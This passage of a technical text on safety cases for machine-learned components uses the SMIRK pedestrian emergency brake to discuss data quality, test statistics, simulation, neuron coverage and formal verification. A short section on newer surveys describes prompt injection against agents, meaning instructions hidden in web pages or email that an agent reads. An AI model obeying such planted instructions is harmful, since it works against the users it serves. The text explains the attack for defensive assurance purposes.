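| | Adaptable | Engineers can easily change the model after deployment | 1 |

The last column is not a ranking. Ashmore and colleagues decline to rank the challenges because the importance of each one depends on the application. A property can also have few open challenges because few people have worked on it, which is probably true of "adaptable".

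### Data management

A set of German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads. Relevance is much harder to establish for SMIRK, because its images come from a simulator. Engineers can check a simulator against reality, but Ashmore and colleagues list as an open challenge how to show that synthetic data suit the real operating domain and don't just reflect the quirks of one simulator. Extending SMIRK's safety case to real roads would therefore mean facing a problem that the whole field had, and that more work on SMIRK alone might not solve.

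Training data can also lack relevance because of leakage, which means they contain information the system won't have in use. For example, if patients who already have a diagnosis have distinctive identifier numbers, a model can learn to recognise the numbers instead of the disease.

To define completeness, Ashmore and colleagues distinguish four sets of inputs:

- *I* is every input the model can accept. For a pedestrian detector this is every possible image of the right size, including random dots.
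- *O*, the operational domain, is the inputs to expect in the intended use.
- *F*, the failure domain, is the inputs that may arrive if another part of the system has failed.
- *A*, the adversarial domain, is the inputs that may arrive during an attack.

The last three are subsets of *I*, and they can overlap. A fly on the camera lens belongs in *O* because it is an effect of the environment, while a cracked lens belongs in *F*. If a data set covered *O* well but contained nothing from *F*, testing on it would not show how the detector behaves when the lens cracks.

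Engineers can search *I* for large regions without any samples. Covering *O* is harder because real road scenes take up only a small, complicated part of the space of possible images, and nobody can specify its boundary. Ashmore and colleagues found partial methods, such as listing the situations a car may meet, but no adequate measure of completeness for either *O* or *A*.

Balance concerns proportions within the data set, so an engineer can check much of it by counting. It is easy to confuse with completeness. If a team collects equal numbers of images of men and women but none of children, the data are balanced by sex but incomplete.

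Accuracy depends partly on labels, and the right label is sometimes unclear. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The Tempe crash involved a similar borderline case, although the investigators did not attribute the error to labels.

Ashmore and colleagues say that only one of the eleven open challenges about data relates to the core process of learning, namely understanding how an imbalance in some feature affects the model. The others are about where the data came from and what they represent. Machine-learning researchers often use the same public data sets, which may be why they have paid less attention to collecting and labelling data. But a safety engineer has no public data set of pedestrians on the roads where a particular car will drive.

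### Model learning

Researchers have put most effort into this stage, and most of the methods concern performance and robustness. Many are standard practice in machine learning, such as combining several models or stopping training before the model fits the noise in its data.

A single score is rarely enough to choose a model. Raising SMIRK's confidence threshold, for example, reduces ghost braking but causes the system to miss more pedestrians. An ROC curve shows this kind of trade-off by plotting the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. The engineer has to pick a point on the curve before the car is on the road. Ashmore and colleagues note that this doesn't work well where conditions keep changing, and they list delaying the choice until the system is running as an open challenge.

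Reusing an existing model saves money, since features learned for face recognition may also help to detect a tired operator. Engineers may also be able to reuse assurance evidence if the assumptions behind it still hold in the new system. But faults carry over too, and there was no established way to make sure that an existing model is free of them.

Methods for interpreting models are either local, explaining one decision, or global, applying to the whole model. Ashmore and colleagues found several local methods, but no global method that gives people useful insight into a complex model and no systematic way to derive global properties from local explanations. This is a serious limitation for assurance cases, whose claims are mostly general. An explanation of why the detector recognised one pedestrian may help an engineer find a bug, but it gives little evidence of whether the detector will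 recognise the next one.

### Model verification

The methods for this stage are mainly testing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has some property. Ashmore and colleagues found more methods for testing than for formal verification. Most of the formal methods apply only to neural networks, and they typically prove that the model's decision stays the same for every input within some distance of a given one.

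It is often unclear what such a proof means for actual driving. The distance is between lists of pixel values, and two images that are close in this sense may not show similar situations. Ashmore and colleagues point out that, for a self-driving car, robustness to changes in image contrast matters less than robustness to changes in the weather. They therefore list connecting requirements to model features as an open challenge.

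Failed proofs have a similar problem. In ordinary software, a counterexample leads the programmer to a block of code, but in a neural network it is only an input that gets the wrong answer, and the engineer still has to work out what to change. One method they describe creates many labelled failures and tabulates their features, which can produce an explanation such as "The model does not identify white cars driving away from us on forest roads". An engineer can then collect more images of that situation. There was no equivalent method for deciding how to change the training procedure.

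Programmers often measure test coverage by counting the lines or branches of code that their tests have run. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because tests on a handful of images can run all of its code without revealing much about its behaviour. Researchers have proposed other measures, based on the data or on the model's internal structure. According to Ashmore and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated in practice how useful a given level of coverage is, so nobody could say how much is enough.

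### Model deployment

A model that passed verification can still fail in the system where it is deployed. The hardware may calculate with different precision, the inputs may drift away from the training data, or people may change their behaviour in response to the model. Ashmore and colleagues describe monitors for the model's inputs, environment, internal state and outputs, but they consider detecting drift in time an unsolved problem for complex data such as images.

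The surveys assume that a learned component will usually be less reliable than a conventional one. The rest of the system therefore has to detect a wrong output and replace it with something acceptable, such as the last good value or the output of a simpler program. The substitute can also be dangerous, as when SMIRK rejects an image of a real person and therefore does not brake.

Another option is to run several models and combine their answers. Ashmore and colleagues note that models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, which supports Salay and colleagues' suggestion to train each on different data. It was unclear how independent the models could be. If two detectors each missed 7% of nearby pedestrians, both would miss the same person about 0.5% of the time (0.07 × 0.07) if their mistakes were fully independent, but 7% of the time if they always made the same mistakes.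 A safety case that multiplies the two rates needs evidence that the mistakes are independent, and Ashmore and colleagues' survey found no settled way to get it.

Updates had the least support. Only two of the methods at this stage deal with them, one for managing the update process and one for controlling which versions are running across a fleet. Ashmore and colleagues suggest that few manufacturers, if any, then had large numbers of autonomous systems in use, so there had been little need for such methods.

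### Sorting by life cycle or by technique

A life-cycle scheme suits developers because they can follow it in the order they work. Schwalbe and Schels also sort methods by life-cycle phase, but they wrote with certification in mind, which helps readers who already have to follow ISO 26262 and want to know what to add to it.

The review of 217 papers on certification is organised by technique. Its six main headings are robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct certification. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Organising the review this way is convenient for researchers, who tend to specialise in one technique. But none of the headings is about data, although nearly a third of the 35 challenges that Ashmore and colleagues list are. Reinforcement learning has its own heading in the review, but only one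 of the 35 challenges is specific to it.

The choice of scheme therefore affects which gaps a survey reveals. A team planning its safety work from a list of techniques could do well under every heading without ever asking whether its images are representative of real roads.

### Which gaps recur

Schwalbe and Schels end with a much shorter list of open problems than Ashmore and colleagues, and most of the problems on it correspond to ones on the longer list.

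| Problem | Ashmore and colleagues | Schwalbe and Schels |
|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Measure completeness over the operating domain; show that synthetic data suit it | Validate that data are representative |
| Proof | Relate proofs to real conditions; extend them beyond neural networks; use failed proofs to improve models | More powerful solvers, the programs that carry out the proofs |
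| Explanation | Find global methods for complex models | Inspect models in ways that come with provable guarantees |
| Independent models | Find out how independent models trained on the same data can be | Validate the diversity of models |
| Knowledge of the application | Use the operating context when choosing measures and training settings | Include expert knowledge |

The surveys agree most firmly on the finding in the first row. It is also the most important finding for an assurance case, because nearly every test result depends on it. The certification review adds little here because it did not treat data as a separate topic.

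The surveys agree that proof is a problem but disagree about why. Schwalbe and Schels want stronger solvers, which suggests that they see network size as the obstacle. Ashmore and colleagues write that scale was a problem at first but that newer tools can handle larger networks, and scale is not among their 35 challenges. They worry more that a proof may cover a property that doesn't matter on the road. Both could be right, because tools can improve while the networks that engineers want to use grow even faster. But the two diagnoses call for different research, because a faster solver would not help to express "the detector works in fog" as a mathematical property.

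They also differ on what explanations should do. Ashmore and colleagues want an explanation to help people understand the model in its context, and one way to check this is to have users try the explanation. A provable guarantee is a stricter requirement and perhaps a different one, because an explanation can be faithful to the model and still be too complicated for anyone to use.

Agreement among the surveys is not independent confirmation. The surveys appeared within about two years of each other and drew on much of the same research, so they could easily share its gaps.

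### What the count of argument-pattern papers found

Odu and colleagues, at York University in Toronto (not the University of York in England), studied how research on argument patterns had developed. They searched IEEE Xplore, Scopus, the ACM Digital Library, Engineering Village and Google Scholar, then followed citation links from the papers they found. One researcher filtered the papers, and a second checked random samples.

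The field is small. It produced very few papers a year before 2009, about four a year from 2009 to 2013, and about eight a year from 2014 to 2018, with a peak of 12 in 2014. Output fell in 2021 and 2022 and then recovered somewhat. Odu and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may explain the fall, but with so few papers it could also be chance.

Their main finding for AI is that "machine learning", "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" now form a cluster of keywords, which they take as a sign that new patterns for learned components are emerging. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. A keyword could enter the analysis if at least two of the 92 papers used it. Two of the 16 most-cited papers have machine learning in their titles, one on medical diagnosis and one on automated driving, both from 2019. They had 41 and 36 citations by December 2023. The most-cited paper, a 2011 proposal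 by Hawkins and colleagues for separating a safety argument from the argument about how much confidence to place in it, had 206, but it had eight more years to collect them.

The University of York had 65 authors in the sample, nearly three times as many as the next institution, the German research institute fortiss. Kelly worked at York, and so did two of the life-cycle survey's three authors. Many of the people who assess these methods therefore belong to the same small community as the people who invented them, though this doesn't make the work wrong.

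### What a survey can establish

A survey can show that a method has been published and what its inventors meant it to do, but this doesn't establish that the method works. Even a careful survey can blur the difference. In Ashmore and colleagues' table of verification methods, a star marks measuring data coverage as supporting the property "comprehensive", but they explain in the text that its practical value had not been demonstrated. A safety case that cited the star as a reason to trust the tests would claim more than the survey supports.

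These surveys do not show whether the published methods reduce accidents. Ashmore and colleagues matched methods to desired properties by reading the research, and Odu and colleagues counted publications. Neither group compared the accident records of systems built with and without a given method. Such a comparison is possible in principle, but it would need many similar systems, honest records and years of use.

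Some surveys check the evidence for benefits. Odu and colleagues describe one by Graydon, who looked at twenty studies that proposed formal assurance arguments, in which some or all of the argument is written in a logical language. In a significant portion of the studies, the claimed advantages were mostly speculative and had no concrete proof. The advantages may still be real, but a bibliometric count would not distinguish such a paper from one with a controlled experiment.

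The rules for choosing papers also affect what a survey finds. Odu and colleagues excluded theses, technical reports, books, papers not in English, and paywalled papers they couldn't get by writing to the authors. These restrictions are common, and listing them at least lets others see what is missing. Still, much practical knowledge about safety cases is in company files and regulators' reports, which a search of this kind won't find. The main text of the life-cycle survey gives no search terms, so a reader can't easily tell whether a missing method doesn't exist or was overlooked. Its stages and activities also draw on experience from more than 15 research projects on autonomous systems, which makes the scheme more realistic but harder for others to reproduce.

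The older surveys fit some kinds of AI much better than others. Ashmore and colleagues intended their scheme to cover many kinds of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, but several of the properties make most sense for supervised learning, where every training example has a right answer. One can count the pedestrians in a set of labelled images, but it is less obvious what the classes are, or what balance would mean, in the text used to train a large language model. A company that builds a product on another company's language model may also have no access to the first two stages. Most of its assurance case then depends on just one of the 35 challenges, making sure that an existing model is free of faults.

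### Newer surveys, and work on agents

More recent reviews tend to cover one part of the problem. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) cites a survey from the same year devoted to specifying safety requirements for learned components in autonomous systems. That survey is relevant to a gap Ashmore and colleagues had found earlier, when there were too few methods for turning requirements into tests and provable properties. The survey shows that people are working on the subject, but not that the gap has narrowed. Better evidence would be, for example, an independent team using one of the new methods on a real system and finding hazards that the old methods missed.

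*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) covers the deployment stage. It is a multivocal review, meaning it includes material from outside academic journals and conferences, and its references include a master's thesis. This seems sensible for monitoring, since the people who run machine learning systems every day may know things they never publish in a journal. However, much of this material has not been peer reviewed.

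*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) covers 157 open-source projects that build agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Unlike a survey of research papers, it can show what developers do. However, open-source projects may differ from commercial ones, and quality assurance is broader than safety.

It cites AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. In the older scheme, such inputs belong to the adversarial domain *A*, and Ashmore and colleagues had already listed completeness over that domain as an open challenge. Someone attacking an image detector has to get something in front of the camera, but an agent that reads web pages and email takes in text from strangers as part of its normal work. For an agent, *A* therefore overlaps heavily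 with *O*, and a test set drawn only from well-meaning users would be incomplete even for ordinary use.

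## Evidence from data, training and testing

Each step in developing a learned component produces evidence for its safety case, and a mistake in an early step can undermine the evidence from every later one. Requirements come first because even a careful test is of little use if the requirement it checks has no connection to harm.

### From a safety requirement to numbers

SMIRK's developers set a single safety requirement for the brake as a whole: it must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues treat the two halves separately. The "if" concerns missed pedestrians, and the "only if" concerns ghost braking. From these they arrive at measurable requirements for the recognition component. Besides the targets of 93% accuracy and at most 7% misses, the component must do the following within 80 metres:

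- produce at most one false detection per thousand images;
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, miss a pedestrian in no more than one of the five;
- locate the pedestrian to within 50 cm;
- process at least ten images a second.

Under the robustness requirements, the component must also recognise people in any upright pose and of any size or appearance. The team thought of size and appearance only when reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the specification line by line.

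The weak point is the source of the numbers. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building the safety case of a learned component, and adapted the other limits from earlier research. They checked that the limits were workable but did not calculate them from a tolerable rate of injury, which is a common gap. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, earlier work had based reliability requirements for machine vision on image changes that don't affect human sight, without relating those requirements to the system's safety objectives.

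*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to connect the safety of a system to the reliability of its components. The method begins with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through each flow of data and asks what would happen if it were late, wrong or missing. The paper's example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines, where a wrong answer from the object detector can lead to a collision with the pipeline. The team then draws a fault tree, which uses AND and OR gates to show how component failures combine to cause an accident. If engineers know what probability of an accident is tolerable, they can work down the tree to set a reliability target for each component.

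For example, suppose, with invented figures, that a collision is tolerable in 1 of every 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian in the car's path, and that the driver fails to react in 1 of 100. A collision happens only if both the driver and the emergency brake fail, so the emergency brake may fail in 1 of 1,000 encounters, or 0.1%. It fails if any of its parts fails, so its failure probability is roughly the sum of theirs. If the radar fails in 0.02% of encounters and the car's brakes in 0.01%, the detector may fail in about 0.07%.

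This calculation multiplies the driver's failure rate by the brake's, which is right only if the two failures are independent. But dusk makes pedestrians harder to see for both, and a driver who trusts the brake may look away. If the driver failed to react in 1 of 10 encounters in which the brake fails, the brake could fail in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. The radar and the car's brakes alone would fail more often than that. The AMLAS guidance asks developers who count on a human as a fallback to allow for people's tendency to rely too much on automation.

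The fault tree also gives a limit per encounter, whereas SMIRK's 7% target is a limit per image. Converting one into the other requires knowing how misses cluster within an encounter.

Someone still has to choose the figure at the top of the tree. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use, such as the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For many autonomous systems, they favour comparison with average human performance. They would compare the underwater robot with human divers, but they expect data on divers' performance to be scarce and urge the industry to start collecting it.

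### Arguing that the data are good enough

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements, grouped under Ashmore's four properties (relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy). They also drew up a matrix linking these to the requirements on the component.

| Property | Example of a requirement | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Images show the operating domain from the car's viewpoint | Code review of the scripts that generated the images, and a manual check of a sample | The simulator may not resemble real roads |
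| Complete | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres and from every angle | Plots of distances, positions and shapes | Nobody can plot a factor they did not think of |
| Balanced | Genders and ages are fairly represented | Comparison with Swedish population and accident figures | The answer depends on which figures one compares with |
| Accurate | The box around a pedestrian is at most 10% too large | The simulator knows where the pedestrian is | Real images would need human labels |

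To make the data complete, the team varied each simulated person's speed, direction, distance and position, which gave 616 scenarios per person and 4,928 for all eight. These scenarios cover the chosen factors well, but the choice of factors can be wrong. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats a warning from ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction. The warning is that a detector may ignore a skateboard because it moves faster than the walkers in the training data. SMIRK's safety case avoids this problem by limiting its claim to people moving slower than 15 km/h, so the claim does not cover faster skateboarders.

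Whether a data set is balanced depends on what it is compared with. Adult men make up 39% of the Swedish population and 31% of the pedestrians in accidents, but 57% of those killed. The team aimed for roughly the proportions among deaths and then added women for fairness, ending with 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. These percentages describe the whole collection, but the training images show only adults, so a claim about balance should name the data set it refers to.

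The test images also have to be separate from the training images. When Borg and colleagues divided their development data into training and tuning sets, they kept all the frames of each video in the same set. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so splitting a video would have meant checking the model against near copies of its training examples. Engineers who had no part in building the model ran the final tests.

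### What training choices can contribute

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors on the training examples. Developers can weight the loss, for instance by counting a missed pedestrian ten times as heavily as a false detection. This tends to reduce misses but increase ghost braking. SMIRK's team kept the default loss and made this trade-off through the confidence threshold instead. Either way, developers decide based on how bad they consider each error, and they can find out how often the errors happen only by testing.

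A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 80% of the detections to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. Other software can use this confidence to decide when to act on a detection. But calibration on one set of images may not carry over to another, and a confidence threshold may not either. Borg and colleagues set their threshold at 0.448 to keep false detections below one per thousand images, with a margin, on their tuning data. On the next set of test images, the rate was 4.2 per thousand. The development data had contained only one kind of object, a cylinder, and the detector misclassified cones and spheres in the test images as people.

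SMIRK's second learned component, which rejects images unlike the training data, reduced the rate to 0.12 per thousand. In the final tests, however, adding it to the detector raised the miss rate for pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2% of images, still below the 7% limit. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of a single figure, the construction worker.

The average of 3.2% does not show this, and the brake's rules could make the effect worse. Once the second component rejects an object, the software keeps rejecting it regardless of what later images contain, so a rejection in one image can prevent the car from braking for a person at all.

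An ensemble combines several models, and disagreement among them can signal that an image is difficult. But models trained on images of the same three adults could all be confident and wrong about a child.

Developers can cite such measures to explain why they expect a model to do well. They still have to test the finished model, because weighting, calibration and ensembles may not work as intended.

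### How many tests are enough

Suppose the detector may fail in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. With *p* as its failure probability, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if they are independent and typical of actual use. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Engineers often call this the rule of three. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If failures occur, they need more:

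| Failures observed | Upper bound | Encounters needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 63,000 |

The 95% describes the test procedure. A detector with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 encounters has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a failure. The probability that the detector meets its target also depends on what one believed about it before the test, so it need not be 95%.

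A detector that meets the target can easily fail such a test. One that is twice as good as required, failing in 1 of 20,000 encounters, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a failure. Even one ten times as good as required fails the test about a quarter of the time. To be likely to pass, a manufacturer therefore needs a detector much better than the target, or a longer test that allows some failures.

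The team also has to choose the number of encounters in advance, because the bound no longer holds if they keep testing until the result looks good. If they retrain the detector after a failure, they have to restart the count from zero.

All of this assumes independent encounters, but video frames are far from independent. If the detector fails to recognise a coat in one image, it will probably fail in the next, because hardly anything has changed. At SMIRK's rate of ten images a second, a four-second approach produces 40 frames, so 30,000 frames come from only 750 such approaches. If all the frames within an approach succeed or fail together, the upper bound is 3/750, or 0.4%, which is 40 times higher than the 0.01% calculated from the frame count.

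The effective number of independent images usually lies between the number of approaches and the total number of images. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates it by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per approach and ρ is the correlation between images from the same approach. With *m* = 40 and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 images are equivalent to about 1,460 independent ones.

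The final test of SMIRK's detector used 208,884 images. The images with pedestrians came from 1,848 scenarios but showed only three different people, so the test provides little evidence of whether the detector can recognise people it has never seen.

The requirement about sequences of images was meant to limit runs of misses. The specification allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the published results use a limit of 3%. The measured figure with both learned components was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. An assessor would have to ask the team which limit it intended.

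### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

A determined test programme can show that a system meets a target of 1 in 10,000 encounters, but some systems have far stricter targets. In civil aviation, the customary limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) examines such targets. By the rule of three, establishing the aviation limit as a 95% bound requires three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand running at once.

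Butler and Finelli argued that building several versions of the software and multiplying their failure rates does not avoid this problem, because separately written programs can share mistakes. Engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which at such low failure rates would again require an infeasible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if a system has run for a certain time without failing, and there is no other strong evidence about it, it has only about a one-in-two chance of running as long again without failing. They also examined other sources of confidence, such as the record of earlier products and the quality of the development process, but did not find that these could make up for the limits of this evidence.

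Self-driving cars have a less extreme version of the problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which again follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

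A fleet of ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in about six weeks at the same speed. But driving that many cars on public roads would expose the public to whatever risk they pose before the test was complete. Software updates also make the mileage less useful, because most of it may come from versions no longer in use.

Testing is still useful, but these results limit what tests can establish by themselves. Any claim in a safety case that goes beyond that limit also needs other evidence.

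### The operational profile

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. An operational profile gives the probability of each kind of input the system will receive in use. Tests that ignore this profile can give badly misleading results.

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. If 90% of encounters happen by day and 10% at night, the overall miss rate is

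0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

Suppose that 99% of the test images were taken by day, perhaps because they were collected during office hours. The test will show about 0.12%, less than half the true rate, even if every label is right. Collecting more images in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

The remedy is to measure the two rates separately and weight them by actual use. This requires enough images from the rare condition. A test with 30,000 independent encounters would include only 300 at night. The expected number of misses among those is 6, and observing 6 would be compatible with a true night-time rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.4%. Night-time misses make up over two-thirds of the total in this example, so the team should put far more of its effort into nights than their 10% share of encounters would suggest.

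The profile can also change after the car goes on sale. If the share of encounters at night rises to 20%, the same detector has a miss rate of 0.48%.

Finding faults and estimating a failure rate require different test inputs. To find faults, engineers pick the cases they expect to go wrong, and *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* notes that a verification set may include examples chosen for a particular purpose. A failure rate calculated from such a set is a poor guide to failures in ordinary use unless someone corrects for the selection.

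### Adding up local failure rates

Dong and colleagues extend the day-and-night calculation to thousands of small regions. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells. For cell *i*, let Opᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in it, and λᵢ the probability that the model misclassifies an input from it. The overall probability of a wrong answer is then

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

They estimate λ in four steps:

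1. Choose cells small enough that everything in one cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from a data set how often each cell will occur in use.
3. Generate slightly altered inputs in each cell and count the model's mistakes.
4. Multiply and add, carrying the uncertainty of each estimate through to the total.

A small demonstration with points in a square used 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' failure rates was 0.30%, but the weighted estimate was 0.49%. Most mistakes happened near the boundary between the two classes, where most points also fell.

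Photographs have far too many possible cells for this, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers that capture its main features, estimate the profile from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells. They tried the method on two public collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each collection they used two models, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, in which the developer trains on images altered to mislead the model.

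| Model | Error on ordinary test images | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |

On CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the models in opposite order. The first model does better on the test images but often changes its answer when the image changes slightly. If such changes are common in use, the second model is safer.

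The MNIST estimates are harder to accept. The model gets 2.35% of real test digits wrong, so its failure probability on similar digits should not be fifty times lower, at 0.047%. This may be because the method tests variations of reconstructed images, which keep the main features of the originals but lose some of the untidiness that makes real handwriting difficult. Anyone quoting 0.047% in a safety case would have to explain the gap.

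Dong and colleagues also applied the method to the simulated underwater robot and to a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Adversarial training improved the underwater robot's estimated reliability. For the wheeled robot, it reduced average precision (a detection score with a maximum of 1) on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. The team warns that such a large loss of accuracy can cancel out the benefit of greater robustness.

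The method depends on seven assumptions, which the team states openly.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal this distance | The data set is too small or noisy to show it |
| The data set reflects actual use | Developers often collect balanced data, or do not yet know how people will use the system |
| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | The cells are too large |
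| The model does better than random guessing in every cell | The model is consistently wrong about some kind of input |
| Inputs within a cell are equally likely | Natural variation, such as lighting, favours some of them |
| The estimates are independent of each other | Dong and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify |
| Most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of cells | The estimates of use or of local failure are themselves poor |

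The fourth assumption is the most worrying for a pedestrian detector. Many cells contain no labelled image, so the method takes the model's majority answer as the correct label. If a detector consistently mistook children for background, the majority answer in an unlabelled cell of images showing children would be "background", and the method would record no failures there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such cells need to be detected in another way or labelled by humans. Their arguments cover only classification, not whether the model locates an object correctly, detects it in time or keeps track of it.

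### Scenarios and simulators

A detector's score on single images is weak evidence of whether the car will stop. Borg and colleagues, for example, counted a detection as false unless the predicted box around a pedestrian closely matched the true one. A badly fitting box around a distant child therefore counted as an error, even though braking would have been right.

They therefore tested the whole brake in the simulator as well. They varied six factors, including the pedestrian's appearance, starting point and speed and the speed of the car. Dividing each factor into a few ranges gave 2,430 combinations. To save time, they chose 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car. These scenarios can find faults that two factors cause jointly, but can miss a fault that needs three, such as one that occurs only when a child runs towards a fast car.

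SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at about 58 km/h, and braking barely slowed it. Both scenarios passed because the only requirement was that braking had started. That requirement is fair for testing the software, but a reader who saw "25 out of 25" might think that nobody had been hit.

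The 25 successes came from scenarios selected systematically rather than sampled at random from actual use, so strictly speaking they give no upper bound on the failure rate. The same result from a random sample would give a bound of about 11%. The systematic selection is useful because it covers combinations that a random sample of this size would probably miss.

Simulators make much larger tests practical. Engineers can run 30,000 dangerous encounters without endangering anyone, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to simulated encounters. If the simulator cannot produce glare on a wet road, no number of runs will reveal that glare blinds the detector.

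Borg and colleagues found this especially limiting for the objects that should not trigger the brake. They used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and the finished system never braked for any of them. But the hazard analysis concerned things like animals and traffic cones, and rejecting a plain geometric shape is weak evidence that the system will ignore a deer or the shadow of a tree.

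Dong and colleagues set three conditions for relying on simulation: there must be reason to believe the simulator is realistic, the scenarios must cover enough of the operating domain, and some tests must take place in the real world. For the brake, engineers could meet the last condition by repeating a sample of the simulated scenarios with dummies on a test track. They should compare the results scenario by scenario, because the overall miss rates can match even when the detector misses different pedestrians in the two sets of tests.

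### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

Engineers of conventional software rely on code coverage, but it reveals little about a neural network. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that the aviation guidelines DO-178C introduced a requirement for a demanding form of coverage, in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

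Neuron coverage is an attempt to do something similar for neural networks. A neuron is one of the network's small calculating units, and a test covers it if the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold. If the tests cover 900 of 1,000 neurons, coverage is 90%. Tools such as DeepXplore and DeepTest alter images to increase coverage and look for wrong answers from the network.

Activating every neuron during testing is only weakly analogous to running every line of code. A line that no test has run could contain any mistake, so it makes sense to run it. An inactive neuron does not correspond to a particular function as a line of code does, and activating it once reveals little about the many combinations in which it can be active with others.

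Experiments suggest that neuron coverage is a poor guide to how well tests find faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images with and without a push towards higher coverage. Tests with higher coverage found fewer defects and had less natural images. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2023), Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage with diversity, using five networks and four data sets. They grouped similar mistakes so that failures with a common cause would count as one fault. A measure of image diversity predicted the number of faults found much better than the coverage measures did.

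These experiments used image classifiers, and another coverage measure might do better on another kind of model. Still, a safety case should not offer high neuron coverage as evidence that few faults remain. Engineers can use coverage to look for unusual inputs, as long as they judge the detector by its performance on those inputs.

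## Evidence from formal verification and run-time monitoring

Tests only sample the inputs a learned component may receive, whereas formal verification can cover a whole set of inputs with a single proof. Some failures will still get through, so run-time monitoring is used to try to catch them while the system is operating.

### Local robustness

Most proofs about image recognition concern local robustness. A network *N* is locally robust at an input *x*, within a distance ε, if

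*N*(*x′*) = *N*(*x*) for every *x′* with ‖*x* − *x′*‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *N*(*x*) is the label the network gives to *x*, and ‖*x* − *x′*‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. If ε is 1/255, each value in an image may go up or down by up to one brightness level out of 255, and the label must stay the same for every combination of these changes.

Testing every combination of changes is infeasible even for tiny images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can go down, stay the same or go up, there are 3³⁰⁷² versions of the image. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, has to cover all of these versions together.

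### Bounds and how they become loose

Interval arithmetic needs the least computation of the methods for proving that a network's label stays the same across a range of inputs. The verifier replaces each input value with a range and calculates the range of every later value, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is still above the highest possible score for "background", the label cannot change.

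Interval arithmetic can overestimate ranges because it doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, *x* − *x* is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two *x*s as independent and gives a range from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or −1 to 1. In a network with many layers, these overestimates accumulate, and the final ranges can be too wide to prove anything.

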